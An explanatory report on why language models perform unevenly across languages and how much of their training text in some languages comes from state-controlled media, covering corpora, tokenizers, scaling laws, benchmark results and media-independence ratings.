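# Unequal Languages and State-Controlled Text in Language Model Training

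## What do "language imbalance" and "state-controlled text" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model gets most of its abilities from training on a huge body of existing writing, mostly from the public web, which has far more writing in some languages than in others. Researchers call a language low-resource if it has little digital text to train on, and many languages with millions of speakers are low-resource.

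State-controlled text creates a second inequality in some languages. Governments own news agencies, newspapers and broadcasters, and often put large numbers of their articles online for free. Where few others publish in the language, those articles make up a noticeable share of the text a model can learn from. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted them in collections of training text and found some of the highest shares in Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial chatbots tend to describe a government more favourably in its country's own language where the press is less free.

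### How a model is made

Training begins with a web crawl, in which software follows links from page to page and downloads what it finds. The best-known crawl is Common Crawl, which a foundation of the same name publishes for anyone to use. Much of a raw crawl is useless for training, so developers strip out menus and advertisements, identify the language of each page, throw away spam and garbled text, and remove duplicates. A small separate program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, the units a model takes in and produces. A common English word is usually one token, while a rarer word, or a word in a language with little text, often breaks into several.

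In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. If it gave probability *p* to the token that does follow, its error is −log *p*, which is close to zero for a confident correct guess and grows as *p* shrinks. The training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the error falls slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The formula doesn't take into account who wrote the text or whether it is true, so a sentence from a ministry counts the same as one from a cookery forum. The model trains on a phrase that appears on a thousand pages roughly a thousand times as often as on a phrase that appears once, unless the filters have removed the copies.

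After the original training run, developers sometimes train the model in the same way on extra text, which is called continued pretraining. Next comes post-training, in which developers use example conversations and ratings of the model's answers to turn a text predictor into an assistant. This shapes the assistant's manner, its refusals and some of its opinions. A finished chatbot may also use retrieval, which means fetching documents when a user asks a question and answering from them. A text can therefore influence an answer even if the model was never trained on it.

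Companies mostly keep their training data secret, and Waight and colleagues say its exact composition is unknown for widely used commercial models. Outsiders therefore study open corpora, which are collections of text that anyone can download and search. CulturaX, a multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl, has about 189 million documents in Chinese alone. FineWeb contains more than 15 trillion tokens from English pages that Common Crawl gathered between mid-2013 and mid-2025. Its companion, FineWeb-2, runs to mid-2024 and contains more than 3 trillion words in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Li and colleagues took their state media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2 rather than the outlets' websites because they wanted to see the text as it reaches models.

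An open corpus only approximates a company's training data, because the company may filter differently or pay for archives that crawlers can't access. Counts based on the corpus also leave out anything the crawl missed, so countries whose state media work mainly through radio and television, such as India, hardly appear.

### Ability and stance

"Language imbalance" covers two things. One is an imbalance in competence, where the model is less able in one language than in another. It misreads the question, makes grammatical mistakes, or gets a sum wrong that it would get right in English. Li and colleagues note that web text in low-resource languages is scarce and often of poor quality. The natural remedy is to find more text.

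The other is an imbalance in stance, where the model gives a different view of the same matter depending on the language of the question. For example, a model can be fluent in Russian, Ukrainian and English and still name a different owner of Crimea in each. Li and colleagues test for this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, asking each question in the language of each claimant and in English.

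Either imbalance can occur without the other. Chinese has plenty of text, yet the chatbots that Waight and colleagues tested gave answers more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Māori has little text, but the state media pages in it come from editorially independent broadcasters, so a model may be weak in Māori without favouring New Zealand's government. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence where a language is scarce in the training data and is spoken mostly in one country. Languages with both imbalances are harder to fix, because adding whatever text exists may improve a model's competence but make the slant worse.

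People who write in Chinese may be warmer about China than people who write in English even without state influence, so a difference in stance does not by itself show that a government caused it. Waight and colleagues call separating the state's influence from such differences between writers their main task. Governments and companies can also act on a model directly. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its answers closely matched Beijing's political preferences, and commentators attributed this to China's power to regulate the company. In the United States, xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic. State-controlled text instead affects models through their training data, so it can influence models from companies over which the government controlling the text has no authority.

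### Which media count as state-controlled

Li and colleagues use "state media" broadly to mean news outlets that a national government owns, operates or heavily influences, including both the BBC and the Russian channel RT. State-controlled media are the narrower group whose editorial line the government decides. The researchers tell the two apart using State Media Monitor, a database that the Media and Journalism Research Center, a think tank, has updated every year since 2021.

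The database rates each outlet on three criteria from State Media Monitor's *A Typology*: funding, ownership and governance, and editorial control. An outlet meets the funding criterion if direct state support makes up at least half of its annual budget. It meets the ownership and governance criterion if the government owns a majority of it or appoints most of its board on political grounds. It meets the editorial control criterion if its journalists cannot make editorial decisions independently. State Media Monitor calls this last criterion the most difficult to assess, and gives weight to editorial statutes that actually bind the management and to independent oversight such as an ombudsman. The combinations of these criteria yield seven levels, which *Independence Under Siege* (Dragomir and Jasin, 2025) briefly defines.

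| Level | Mainly state-funded? | State-owned or state-appointed? | State controls coverage? | An outlet at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-Controlled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Al Jazeera, Qatar |
| Captured Public | No, or unproven | Yes | Yes | Xinhua, China (2026) |
| Captured Private | Often dependent on state contracts or advertising | No | Yes | Brunei Press (2026) |
| Independent State-Funded and Managed | Yes | Yes | No | Central News Agency, Taiwan (2026) |
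| Independent State-Funded | Yes | No | No | Teleradio-Moldova (2025) |
| Independent State-Managed | No | Yes | No | NHK, Japan |
| Independent Public | No | No | No | BBC, United Kingdom |

Li and colleagues group the seven levels into two categories, counting the top three as controlled and the other four as independent, so the division depends only on editorial control, the criterion that is hardest to measure. Using the same division, Dragomir (2026), in *Independent by Exception*, counts 493 of 588 outlets and media groups worldwide (83.8 per cent) as controlled or captured. Only 18 reach the most independent level.

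Xinhua, China's national news agency, shows why the two-way split is sometimes more useful than the full scale. In its 2026 budget document, Xinhua tells staff that they are Party people before they are Xinhua people. Yet State Media Monitor's *Xinhua* (2026) moved the agency down a level that year, from State-Controlled to Captured Public. Xinhua's accounts showed that only 29.3 per cent of its resources came directly from the state budget. About half came from customers it does not name, some of them perhaps government bodies, and the raters could not prove that state money exceeded 50 per cent. Outlets that publish no accounts keep the State-Controlled label. Fifteen Asian outlets made the same move as Xinhua in 2026, and none of these outlets, including Xinhua, changed category in the two-way split. State Media Monitor's *State and Public Media in Asia in 2026* attributes most of that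 year's changes to better evidence about money and ownership.

The BBC sits at the other end. A licence fee from households brings in about 65 per cent of its income, and a Royal Charter guarantees its editorial independence, although the government keeps powers over appointments, funding and the charter's renewal. In October 2025 the regulator Ofcom ruled that a BBC documentary on Gaza had materially misled viewers. The BBC also apologised for an edit that gave the mistaken impression that Donald Trump had directly called for violence. State Media Monitor's *British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC)* treats these as failures of standards, not as proof that ministers direct the coverage.

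Al Jazeera fits the scheme less neatly. The network rejects its State-Controlled label and says that the Qatari government neither owns nor controls it. State Media Monitor's *Al Jazeera Media Network (AJMN)* (2024), however, reports that the network's chairman and director general come from the ruling family, and cites outside estimates that the state supplies more than 90 per cent of its money. The label also doesn't distinguish between Al Jazeera English's field reporting and investigations, which the profile notes have often won praise, and coverage of Qatar's own affairs and rulers, which remains effectively off limits.

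Labels also change when the outlets themselves change. The U.S. Agency for Global Media, the federal body that runs Voice of America and funds Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, was rated independent from 2022 to 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration brought it under direct control, froze funds and purged its management, and the raters moved it straight to State-Controlled. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) also bases the current rating on reported interference in coverage. In January 2026 the broadcaster NPR reported that an executive had urged editors of the Persian service not to book guests who might criticise the president. The law protecting the agency's professional independence remained in force throughout.

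This affects counts of training text. Li and colleagues, for example, apply the 2025 labels to every year of their data, so a Voice of America article from 2014 counts as controlled although the agency was still rated independent as late as 2024. More than half of the American pages in their English data are controlled under the 2025 labels, but all of them would have been independent under the 2024 labels. Li and colleagues also apply the agency's label to Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, although State Media Monitor says that these separately incorporated networks need their own assessments. The opposite error can occur with Indonesia's public television and radio, which gained an independent rating in 2025 and lost it in 2026, so a dataset with 2025 labels treats them as independent. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that the rise of controlled outlets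 in English web data over time looks much the same under the 2022 labels.

### Publishing, scripting and censoring

A government's influence on text extends beyond the outlets it controls, so ratings of individual outlets don't capture all of it. The most obvious route is publishing, as with Xinhua's wire service, which runs in 15 languages and supplies more than 8,200 news organisations. Some state text also reaches model developers without a web crawl. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, supplies them with a curated training corpus, according to State Media Monitor's *China*.

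A state can also script what others publish. On sensitive stories, China's propaganda authorities tell the media to "use only Xinhua releases", according to Lingua Sinica's *Xinhua News Agency*, and the same wording then appears in many outlets, including commercial ones. Waight and colleagues use 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government-written scripts, along with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought through approved content. They call both sets state-coordinated media, meaning text that the state has scripted or curated. Outside China, four Voice of America journalists allege in a March 2026 lawsuit that managers made them publish White House talking points almost word for word. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case.

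Censorship removes text from the training data that might have contradicted the state's version. Waight and colleagues describe it as the counterpart to coordination, which floods the data with that version.

Researchers can detect some of these routes much better than others. Li and colleagues search the corpora for the web addresses of known outlets. This finds what a state publishes under its own name but misses scripted articles on commercial sites. Waight and colleagues search for long runs of matching words, which finds copies on any site. Only 12 per cent of the documents they matched came from a known government or news site. Neither method can find an article that a censor deleted or that a cautious editor never commissioned. Counts of state text in training data are therefore better read as minimums for a state's influence on the written record.

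### Why a controlled source is not always a false one

Scholars usually call such material propaganda. Waight and colleagues avoid the word because politicians also use it to attack media they dislike. Related labels have the same problem. During a row in 2023 over the football presenter Gary Lineker, prominent British politicians called the BBC a "state broadcaster", a label that Index on Censorship's *Repeat after me* (2023) rejected as inaccurate. "State-controlled" is a narrower claim, which evidence about budgets, boards and editorial orders can support or undermine.

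The term "state-controlled" describes who decides what an outlet publishes, so a given sentence in state-controlled text may be true or false. Li and colleagues explicitly pass no judgement on the truthfulness of any outlet. Much of what a controlled agency prints is ordinary news, and for some questions it is the best source available. Under rules that date from 1950, for example, Xinhua's text of a central government announcement prevails wherever versions differ. In the articles on Crimea in their dataset, state-controlled Russian outlets wrote that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while state-controlled Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. The Ukrainian wording fits the territory's internationally recognised status.

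State control affects the choice of subjects and words more reliably than it affects factual accuracy. A reader could check every sentence of an archive that never examines Qatar's ruling family, find no error, and still come away with a poor idea of how Qatar is governed. A filter that tested pages for factual accuracy would keep the whole archive.

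## Why do language models work better in some languages than in others?

For the strongest models, the gap between languages on standard exams is now small. In Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, the company lists its Claude models' scores on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's score in English. These are the figures for six of the languages as of November 2026:

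| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Fable 5.2 scores only 1.5 per cent lower in Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers, mostly in Nigeria, than in English. Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, scores 13 per cent lower. The languages rank in nearly the same order for every model, but the gap between Spanish and Yoruba scores is 1.3 points for Fable and 11.1 for Haiku.

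These percentages make the gap look somewhat smaller than it is. The questions have four possible answers, so a model that understood no Yoruba would still get about a quarter of them right by guessing. If that model scored 90 per cent in English, its Yoruba score from guessing alone would be 28 per cent of its English score. Anthropic also ran every model at the highest setting for reasoning before answering, so the figures show the models at their best.

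The gap has been closing quickly. In an earlier version of Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, scored 80.3 per cent in Yoruba, but on a different version of the test, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. *M-GATE* (2026), which compares successive models on translation, is a better guide to the trend. Over the period it covers, average scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 in high-resource languages, which had little room left to improve. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in low-resource languages.

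Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and adapt, lag much further behind. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of 14 models on medical questions, the proprietary models averaged between 79 and 84 per cent in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while none of the open or medical models scored above 60 per cent. Scores for the middle half of the models spanned 8.5 points in English and 44.4 in Zulu, so the choice of model matters far more to a Zulu speaker. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, shows a similar split. In mathematics, the score of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash fell only from 99.2 in English to 96.4 in the low-resource languages, while the open-weight models' scores fell steeply. This is a disadvantage for communities that want to adapt a model to their own language, because they usually have to start from an open one.

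### What exam scores miss

On a multiple-choice exam, a model only has to recognise an answer, without writing in the language or working through a long passage in it. Harder tests often show larger gaps between languages. On the simple algorithmic puzzles in *XLGoBench* (2026), models scored close to 100 per cent in every language. Differences appeared only at intermediate complexity and were widest in Tamil and Telugu.

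*PLURAMATH* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 500 mathematics problems, from school to olympiad level, in high-resource languages and 18 underrepresented ones. Native speakers checked the translations into the underrepresented languages. The average gap in scores between the two groups was 2.15 points. It was 0.67 for Greek and Polish but 4.86 for Amharic and for Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia with about a million speakers. The gaps look small partly because scores were low in all the languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 16.2 in the high-resource languages and 15.7 in the others, on a scale that gives most weight to the hardest problems.

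The low scores are also partly due to a limit on response length. The researchers allowed each response about 2,000 tokens, including the reasoning, and many models ran out before reaching an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, gave an answer in the required form only about a quarter of the time in both high-resource and underrepresented languages. Its nearly equal scores in the two groups are therefore a poor measure of its mathematical ability in either. The human checks are more informative. In the underrepresented languages, models more often switched out of the language of the question, frequently into English, and their reasoning was less coherent.

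The loss is larger in reading comprehension, though its size is hard to determine. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same articles in 18 languages. The questions and answers were always in English, so only the language of the article changed. On questions that required inference or synthesis, the models scored about 17 per cent lower with articles in other languages than with the English originals. Most of that loss appeared even in Portuguese, which has plenty of training text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the other 16 languages was 0.077 below English but only 0.016 below Portuguese.

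The scoring may account for part of the drop from English. It measured how many words a model's answer shared with a reference answer, and many reference answers were written from the English article. A model that read the English version could repeat its wording, while a model that read a translation had to choose its own English words. Human judges, who could allow for a paraphrase, still preferred the answers from higher-resource languages in 61.6 per cent of the pairs where they had a preference. Even so, the difference between Portuguese and the smaller languages is the safer estimate of the effect of scarcity. The articles also cover a narrow range of writing, since the Jehovah's Witnesses, who translate into an unusually large number of languages, published all of them.

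### Safety behaviour also varies

Whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend on the language, and English is not always the safest. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that GPT and Claude models were mostly safer in English than in other languages, while Grok and DeepSeek models showed the reverse. Many of those models date from 2024 and 2025.

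The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, acknowledges in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely happens outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages. The brief also describes a joint exercise in which government institutes, led by Singapore's, tested models in ten languages. Automated graders and human experts disagreed noticeably in several of these languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu, so safety scores that rest only on an automated grader are less trustworthy in such languages than in English.

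### Too little text

The most consistent explanation for weak performance in a language is a shortage of training text. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) compared models' grammatical accuracy in 101 languages with the amount of text each language has in Common Crawl. The test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table shows the average score of the largest models from six open-weight families, one from each.

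| Text in Common Crawl | Languages | Examples | Correct before post-training (%) | Correct after post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion tokens | 7 | English, Russian, Spanish | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | Portuguese, Dutch, Turkish | 93.9 | 89.9 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | Gujarati, Welsh, Breton | 83.2 | 79.0 |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | Abkhaz, Gothic, Nheengatu | 65.3 | 62.5 |

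Every language in the top row has at least ten thousand times as much text as any language in the bottom row. The bottom-row languages have so little text that a given verb form may appear in it only once or never. That row also includes ancient languages such as Gothic, so it exaggerates the difficulty for languages that people still write.

Other tests also found that models tend to do better in languages with more resources. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), whose data include the 2024 model GPT-4o, performance was consistently better in English than in the African languages. It was middling in Zulu and Hausa, which have a moderate amount of text in FineWeb-2, and weakest in Wolof, which has little. Hämmerl and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.65 between how well resourced a language is and how well models do mathematics in it. da Silva and Eicher also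 checked script type and the number of tokens per word, but only the level of resources was clearly related to the loss in comprehension.

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text is available in it. Odia, an Indian language with about 35 million native speakers, falls into the second-lowest of the six resource classes that Hämmerl and colleagues use, while Catalan, with about four million, falls into the second-highest. The amount of available text depends on how much people have written and put online in a form that crawlers can reach. In languages with little such text, state media can make up a noticeable share of it.

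### What a tokenizer does to a sentence

Even the text that exists may not count fully. UTF-8, the common standard for storing text on computers as bytes, uses different numbers of bytes for different scripts. An English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, a consonant takes three bytes and an attached vowel sign three more.

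Most tokenizers use a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, and joins them into a new unit. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full, often at tens of thousands of units. If most of the sample is English, most of the joins produce English words or parts of them, and words in other scripts stay split into smaller units.

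Take the sentence "Water is life." in English and in Hindi, जल ही जीवन है। The English version has 14 characters and takes 14 bytes. The Hindi version also has 14, counting vowel signs and spaces separately, but 11 of them take three bytes each, which makes 36 bytes in all. Three invented tokenizers would treat the two sentences as follows:

| Tokenizer | Tokens in English | Tokens in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
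| No joins, one token per byte | 14 | 36 |
| Mostly English sample: whole English words, single Hindi characters | 4 | 14 |
| Balanced sample: whole words in both languages | 4 | 5 |

Researchers call the average number of tokens per word a tokenizer's fertility. With the mostly English tokenizer, it's about 1.3 for the English sentence and 3.5 for the Hindi one. Real differences can be larger. In 2023, researchers found that the same text can take more than 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

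Developers charge by the token, and a model can take in only so many tokens at once, so high fertility means a Hindi speaker may pay more and fit less into a conversation. In training, a billion tokens hold less content in Hindi than in English. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Token Tax* that doubling the tokens makes training four times as expensive, because a model compares each token in a passage with the others. That seems too high for the usual way of training, in which developers cut text into passages of a fixed length, so a language with high fertility fills more passages, not longer ones. A common estimate of the computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so doubling the tokens would double the cost.

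It is harder to establish whether higher fertility also makes answers worse. Lundin and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on exam questions in 16 African languages. The models scored an average of 30 points lower than they did in English, a much larger gap than the best models have now. The researchers could count tokens for ten of the models, and they plotted accuracy against fertility for each of those models in each of five subjects. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 cases. The slope was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after a correction for running so many tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

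The fifty slopes in the same direction all come from the same 16 languages, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. A language with little text also gets few joins in the tokenizer, so high fertility and scarce training data tend to occur together. Lundin and colleagues say that their regressions don't separate the two. Showing that the tokenizer itself matters requires an experiment that changes only the tokenizer.

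### Sharing one model among many languages

A multilingual model uses the same parameters for all its languages. This can help a language with little training text, because much of what a model learns from Spanish also applies to Catalan. It can also hurt, because the languages share the model's limited capacity. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The experiments used MADLAD-400, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl that covers more than 400 languages. In that corpus, Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each have less than 0.3 per cent as many tokens as English.

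They summarise the results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the model's average prediction error on new text in one language, the target language. *E* is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. *N* is the number of parameters, and $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective amount of training data. The researchers fit *A*, *B*, α and β to the experiments. Error falls as the model or the data grows, but each further increase helps less.

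The effective data combine text in the target language with text in other languages:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_i \tau_i S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}} S(D_{\text{other}})$$

$D_t$ is the number of training tokens in the target language. Each $D_i$ is the number in one of up to three other languages that make up a large part of the training mixture, and $D_{\text{other}}$ counts the rest. The weights τ convert these other tokens into an equivalent number of target-language tokens. If Spanish had a weight of 0.2 for Catalan, five Spanish tokens would count as one Catalan token.

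The function *S* allows for repetition. When a language has only *U* distinct tokens, developers often run through them several times. The first pass counts in full. After that, the formula is

$$S(D) = U\left[1 + \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda(D/U - 1)}}{\lambda}\right]$$

where λ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. However often the text repeats, its worth never exceeds *U*(1 + 1/λ). With a λ of 0.5, for example, endless repetition would be worth no more than three times the original text. The experiments show this limit at work in Hindi and Swahili, where the returns from further training shrank after many passes through the same pages.

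The formula also shows why a given amount of text matters most in a small language. Adding or removing a million tokens barely changes $D_{\text{eff}}$ for English but can change it a good deal for Wolof.

### Which languages help each other

To find which languages help each other most, Longpre and colleagues built a 38-by-38 table of target and helper languages. They measured 80 of the 1,444 combinations directly and estimated the rest from other training results. For each measurement, they trained one model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone, then trained a second on an even mixture of the target and helper languages until it reached the same error. If the second model needs *T* billion tokens, the score is 2 − *T*/42. A score of zero means the helper made no difference, because the second model needed 84 billion tokens, including the same 42 billion in the target language.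 The score would be 0.5 if it needed 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needed 105 billion.

English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main version of the table, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian, or Indonesian and Malay, also helped each other. Most combinations did less well. The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't, so on average the second language hindered learning even when the script was the same. Urdu and Pashto had markedly negative scores with every other language in the table.

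A language that helps another doesn't always benefit from it in return. French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but across all the pairs, the benefit in one direction had no significant relation to the benefit in the other. A developer who wants to improve Persian can't assume that Chinese will help just because Persian helps Chinese.

### The price of adding languages

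Competition for space in a model has the name "curse of multilinguality". To measure it, Longpre and colleagues fit another version of the scaling law, with *K* for the number of languages:

$$L = E + K^{\phi}\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + K^{\psi}\,\frac{B}{D_t^{\beta}}$$

The exponent φ was 0.11. Because it is positive, a model must be larger to handle more languages with the same error. The exponent ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own as others are added, because training on one language improves the model's performance in others.

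A developer who wants to serve four times as many languages without making any of them worse needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32 per cent less text per language. The computation rises about 3.8 times, almost as much as the number of languages. So the curse is mild for a developer who can afford a larger model. It affects small models more, which fits Anthropic's table, where Haiku falls furthest behind in Yoruba.

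The recipe assumes that the model trains equally on every language and that there is enough text to do so without repetition. Neither assumption holds for a language with ten million tokens on the web. Using a larger model adds capacity for a language like Abkhaz but does not fix the shortage of text to train on.

Longpre and colleagues also compared training a model for one language from scratch with continuing to train an existing multilingual model. Starting from scratch became the better choice only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A low-resource language has far less text than that, so its developers are better off building on a multilingual model and accepting whatever it has learned from other languages.

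### Post-training mostly in English

Text for pretraining exists in hundreds of languages, but post-training data are rare outside the largest ones because people have to write or check them. Chen and Jumelet tested how post-training affects grammar by comparing each model before and after it.

Chen and Jumelet's table shows that accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 points after post-training at every level of resources. They nevertheless conclude that low-resource languages are hurt most, which is consistent with the table when losses are measured as a share of accuracy above chance. In the seven largest languages, models scored 47.9 points above chance before post-training and lost 3.3 of them, or about 7 per cent. In the smallest languages, they scored only 15.3 points above chance and lost 2.8, or about 18 per cent.

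The loss depends heavily on the developer. Google's Gemma 4 fell from 97.8 to 87.0 per cent in the group that includes Dutch and Turkish, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 fell only from 95.6 to 94.4. This suggests that careful training can avoid most of the loss. Some of the loss may also come from the test, since the researchers gave the original models plain sentences but put the same sentences in a chat format for the assistants.

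Post-trained models also have more grammatical knowledge than their answers show. When Chen and Jumelet asked models which of two sentences was correct, they chose the right one 69.6 per cent of the time, but they gave it the higher probability 78.3 per cent of the time. Adding a short introduction in the language of the sentence raised that to 80.6 per cent. A test that uses English instructions may therefore underrate a model in other languages.

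### Are some languages simply harder?

All these causes are matters of data and engineering. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on whether some languages are also harder for any model to learn. In *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, they conclude that the gaps come mostly from design choices. They point out that children reliably learn whichever language surrounds them, although some constructions take longer in one language than in another.

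Studies from 2018 found that language models did worse in languages that pack a lot of grammar into each word. In Turkish, for example, *evlerimizden* means "from our houses" and consists of *ev* (house), *ler* (plural), *imiz* (our) and *den* (from). Researchers took the result as a sign of inherent difficulty, and it is the best evidence for that view. But most of the disadvantage went away when later studies controlled for how the tokenizer splits words and for the real amount of text in each language. A word with dozens of forms gives a model few examples of each form, but if the tokenizer splits the word into its grammatical parts, the model can learn *den* once and reuse it in other words that contain it.

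Shani and colleagues recommend tokenizers that split words into their meaningful parts and divide the vocabulary more evenly among languages. They also recommend balancing training data by content rather than by tokens, so that a language that needs more bytes to express the same content doesn't get less training for the same nominal share. These proposals are sensible, but the review probably understates how hard the remaining gap is to close.

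Language models do not always perform best in English. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3, models from 2024 and early 2025, in 12 languages. The questions were short puzzles about who did what to whom. GPT-4o got 94 per cent right in Spanish, 92 per cent in Catalan and 82 per cent in English. DeepSeek-V3 got 93 per cent in Italian and 75 per cent in English. The paper also cites a comparison of 26 languages in which Romance languages, Polish and Russian generally beat English at finding information in long documents.

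English has the most training text and the most compactly encoded script, so neither factor can explain these results. Catalan probably benefits from its closeness to Spanish, since all three models did better in languages whose vocabulary resembles Spanish. In Japanese, the models got only 51 to 59 per cent of the questions right, while native speakers got 98 per cent. The questions were evidently easy for people, which counts against the idea that the language itself is hard. A shortage of data can't be the reason either, because Japanese has plenty of text online. Newer models may no longer have the problem.

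In *Alignment without Transfer* (November 2026), von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu ran a more direct test. They trained 39 small models, each with a billion parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese alone, or on English paired with one of the others. Every tokenizer had a vocabulary of about 64,000 units, but one spread it over 419 languages and others over 20, five or two. Changing only the tokenizer let them vary the fertility while keeping the training data the same, which the comparisons of African languages could not do.

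Tokenizers that covered fewer languages lowered the prediction error for every language pair, partly because the models read more text for the same number of tokens. Sentences with the same meaning in both languages also produced more similar patterns inside the models, and facts were more likely to be stored in the same place. To test where facts were stored, von Rad and colleagues switched off the hundred units that mattered most for a fact in one language and measured the damage in the other. When the tokenizer covered only Arabic and English, the damage in the second language was 33 per cent of the damage in the first, compared with 10 per cent when it covered more languages.

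Changing the tokenizer didn't make one language more useful for learning another. With the amount of text in the target language held constant, adding English helped French, made little difference to German and slightly hurt Arabic and Chinese. This ranking was the same with all four tokenizers, and the average effect on the target language varied by less than half a percentage point. Poor tokenization therefore doesn't explain why languages in different scripts help each other less.

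The experiment covers only two languages that share the Latin script with English and two that don't, so some other difference between the two pairs could be the cause. The models were small, and von Rad and colleagues trained each version only once. All five languages have plenty of text, so the experiment doesn't show how a fairer tokenizer would affect transfer to a language with little text.

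Still, the result suggests that design choices explain only part of the gap. Arabic gains less from English text than French does, but this isn't evidence that Arabic is harder than English. Much of the disadvantage arises because most training corpora are mostly English. A better tokenizer can improve a model's Arabic, but this evidence suggests that it can't make English text as useful as Arabic text for learning Arabic.

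## How much of a language's training text comes from state-controlled media?

In most large languages, government-controlled outlets supply a small part of the web text that models train on. Judging by web address, they account for less than 1 per cent of pages in English, Chinese and Russian, but at least 10 per cent in Uyghur, which is spoken mainly in Xinjiang in north-western China. Counting by copied wording instead gives a higher share for Chinese, 1.64 per cent overall and about 24 per cent for pages on one political subject.

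### Counting pages by web address

Li and colleagues took State Media Monitor's list of outlets and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to propose a web address for each newspaper, channel and station. They then checked the addresses by hand, which gave them 1,183 addresses in 173 countries. They extracted every page at those addresses from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, then dropped countries with fewer than 10,000 such pages and languages with fewer than 100,000 pages of any kind. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

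The last column gives the share of each language's FineWeb-2 pages that comes from state-controlled outlets. It is the product of two reported figures, the share of the language's pages that comes from state media and the share of those pages that comes from controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | From state media (%) | Controlled part of that (%) | Controlled share of all pages (%) |
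|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 586,000 | 7.0 | 95.5 | 6.7 |
| Khmer | 1.59 million | 6.8 | 85.1 | 5.8 |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3 | 62.8 | 5.2 |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3 | 83.3 | 4.4 |
| Tibetan | 161,000 | 4.4 | 97.9 | 4.3 |
| Turkish | 95.1 million | 3.4 | 91.4 | 3.1 |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0 | 94.0 | 0.9 |
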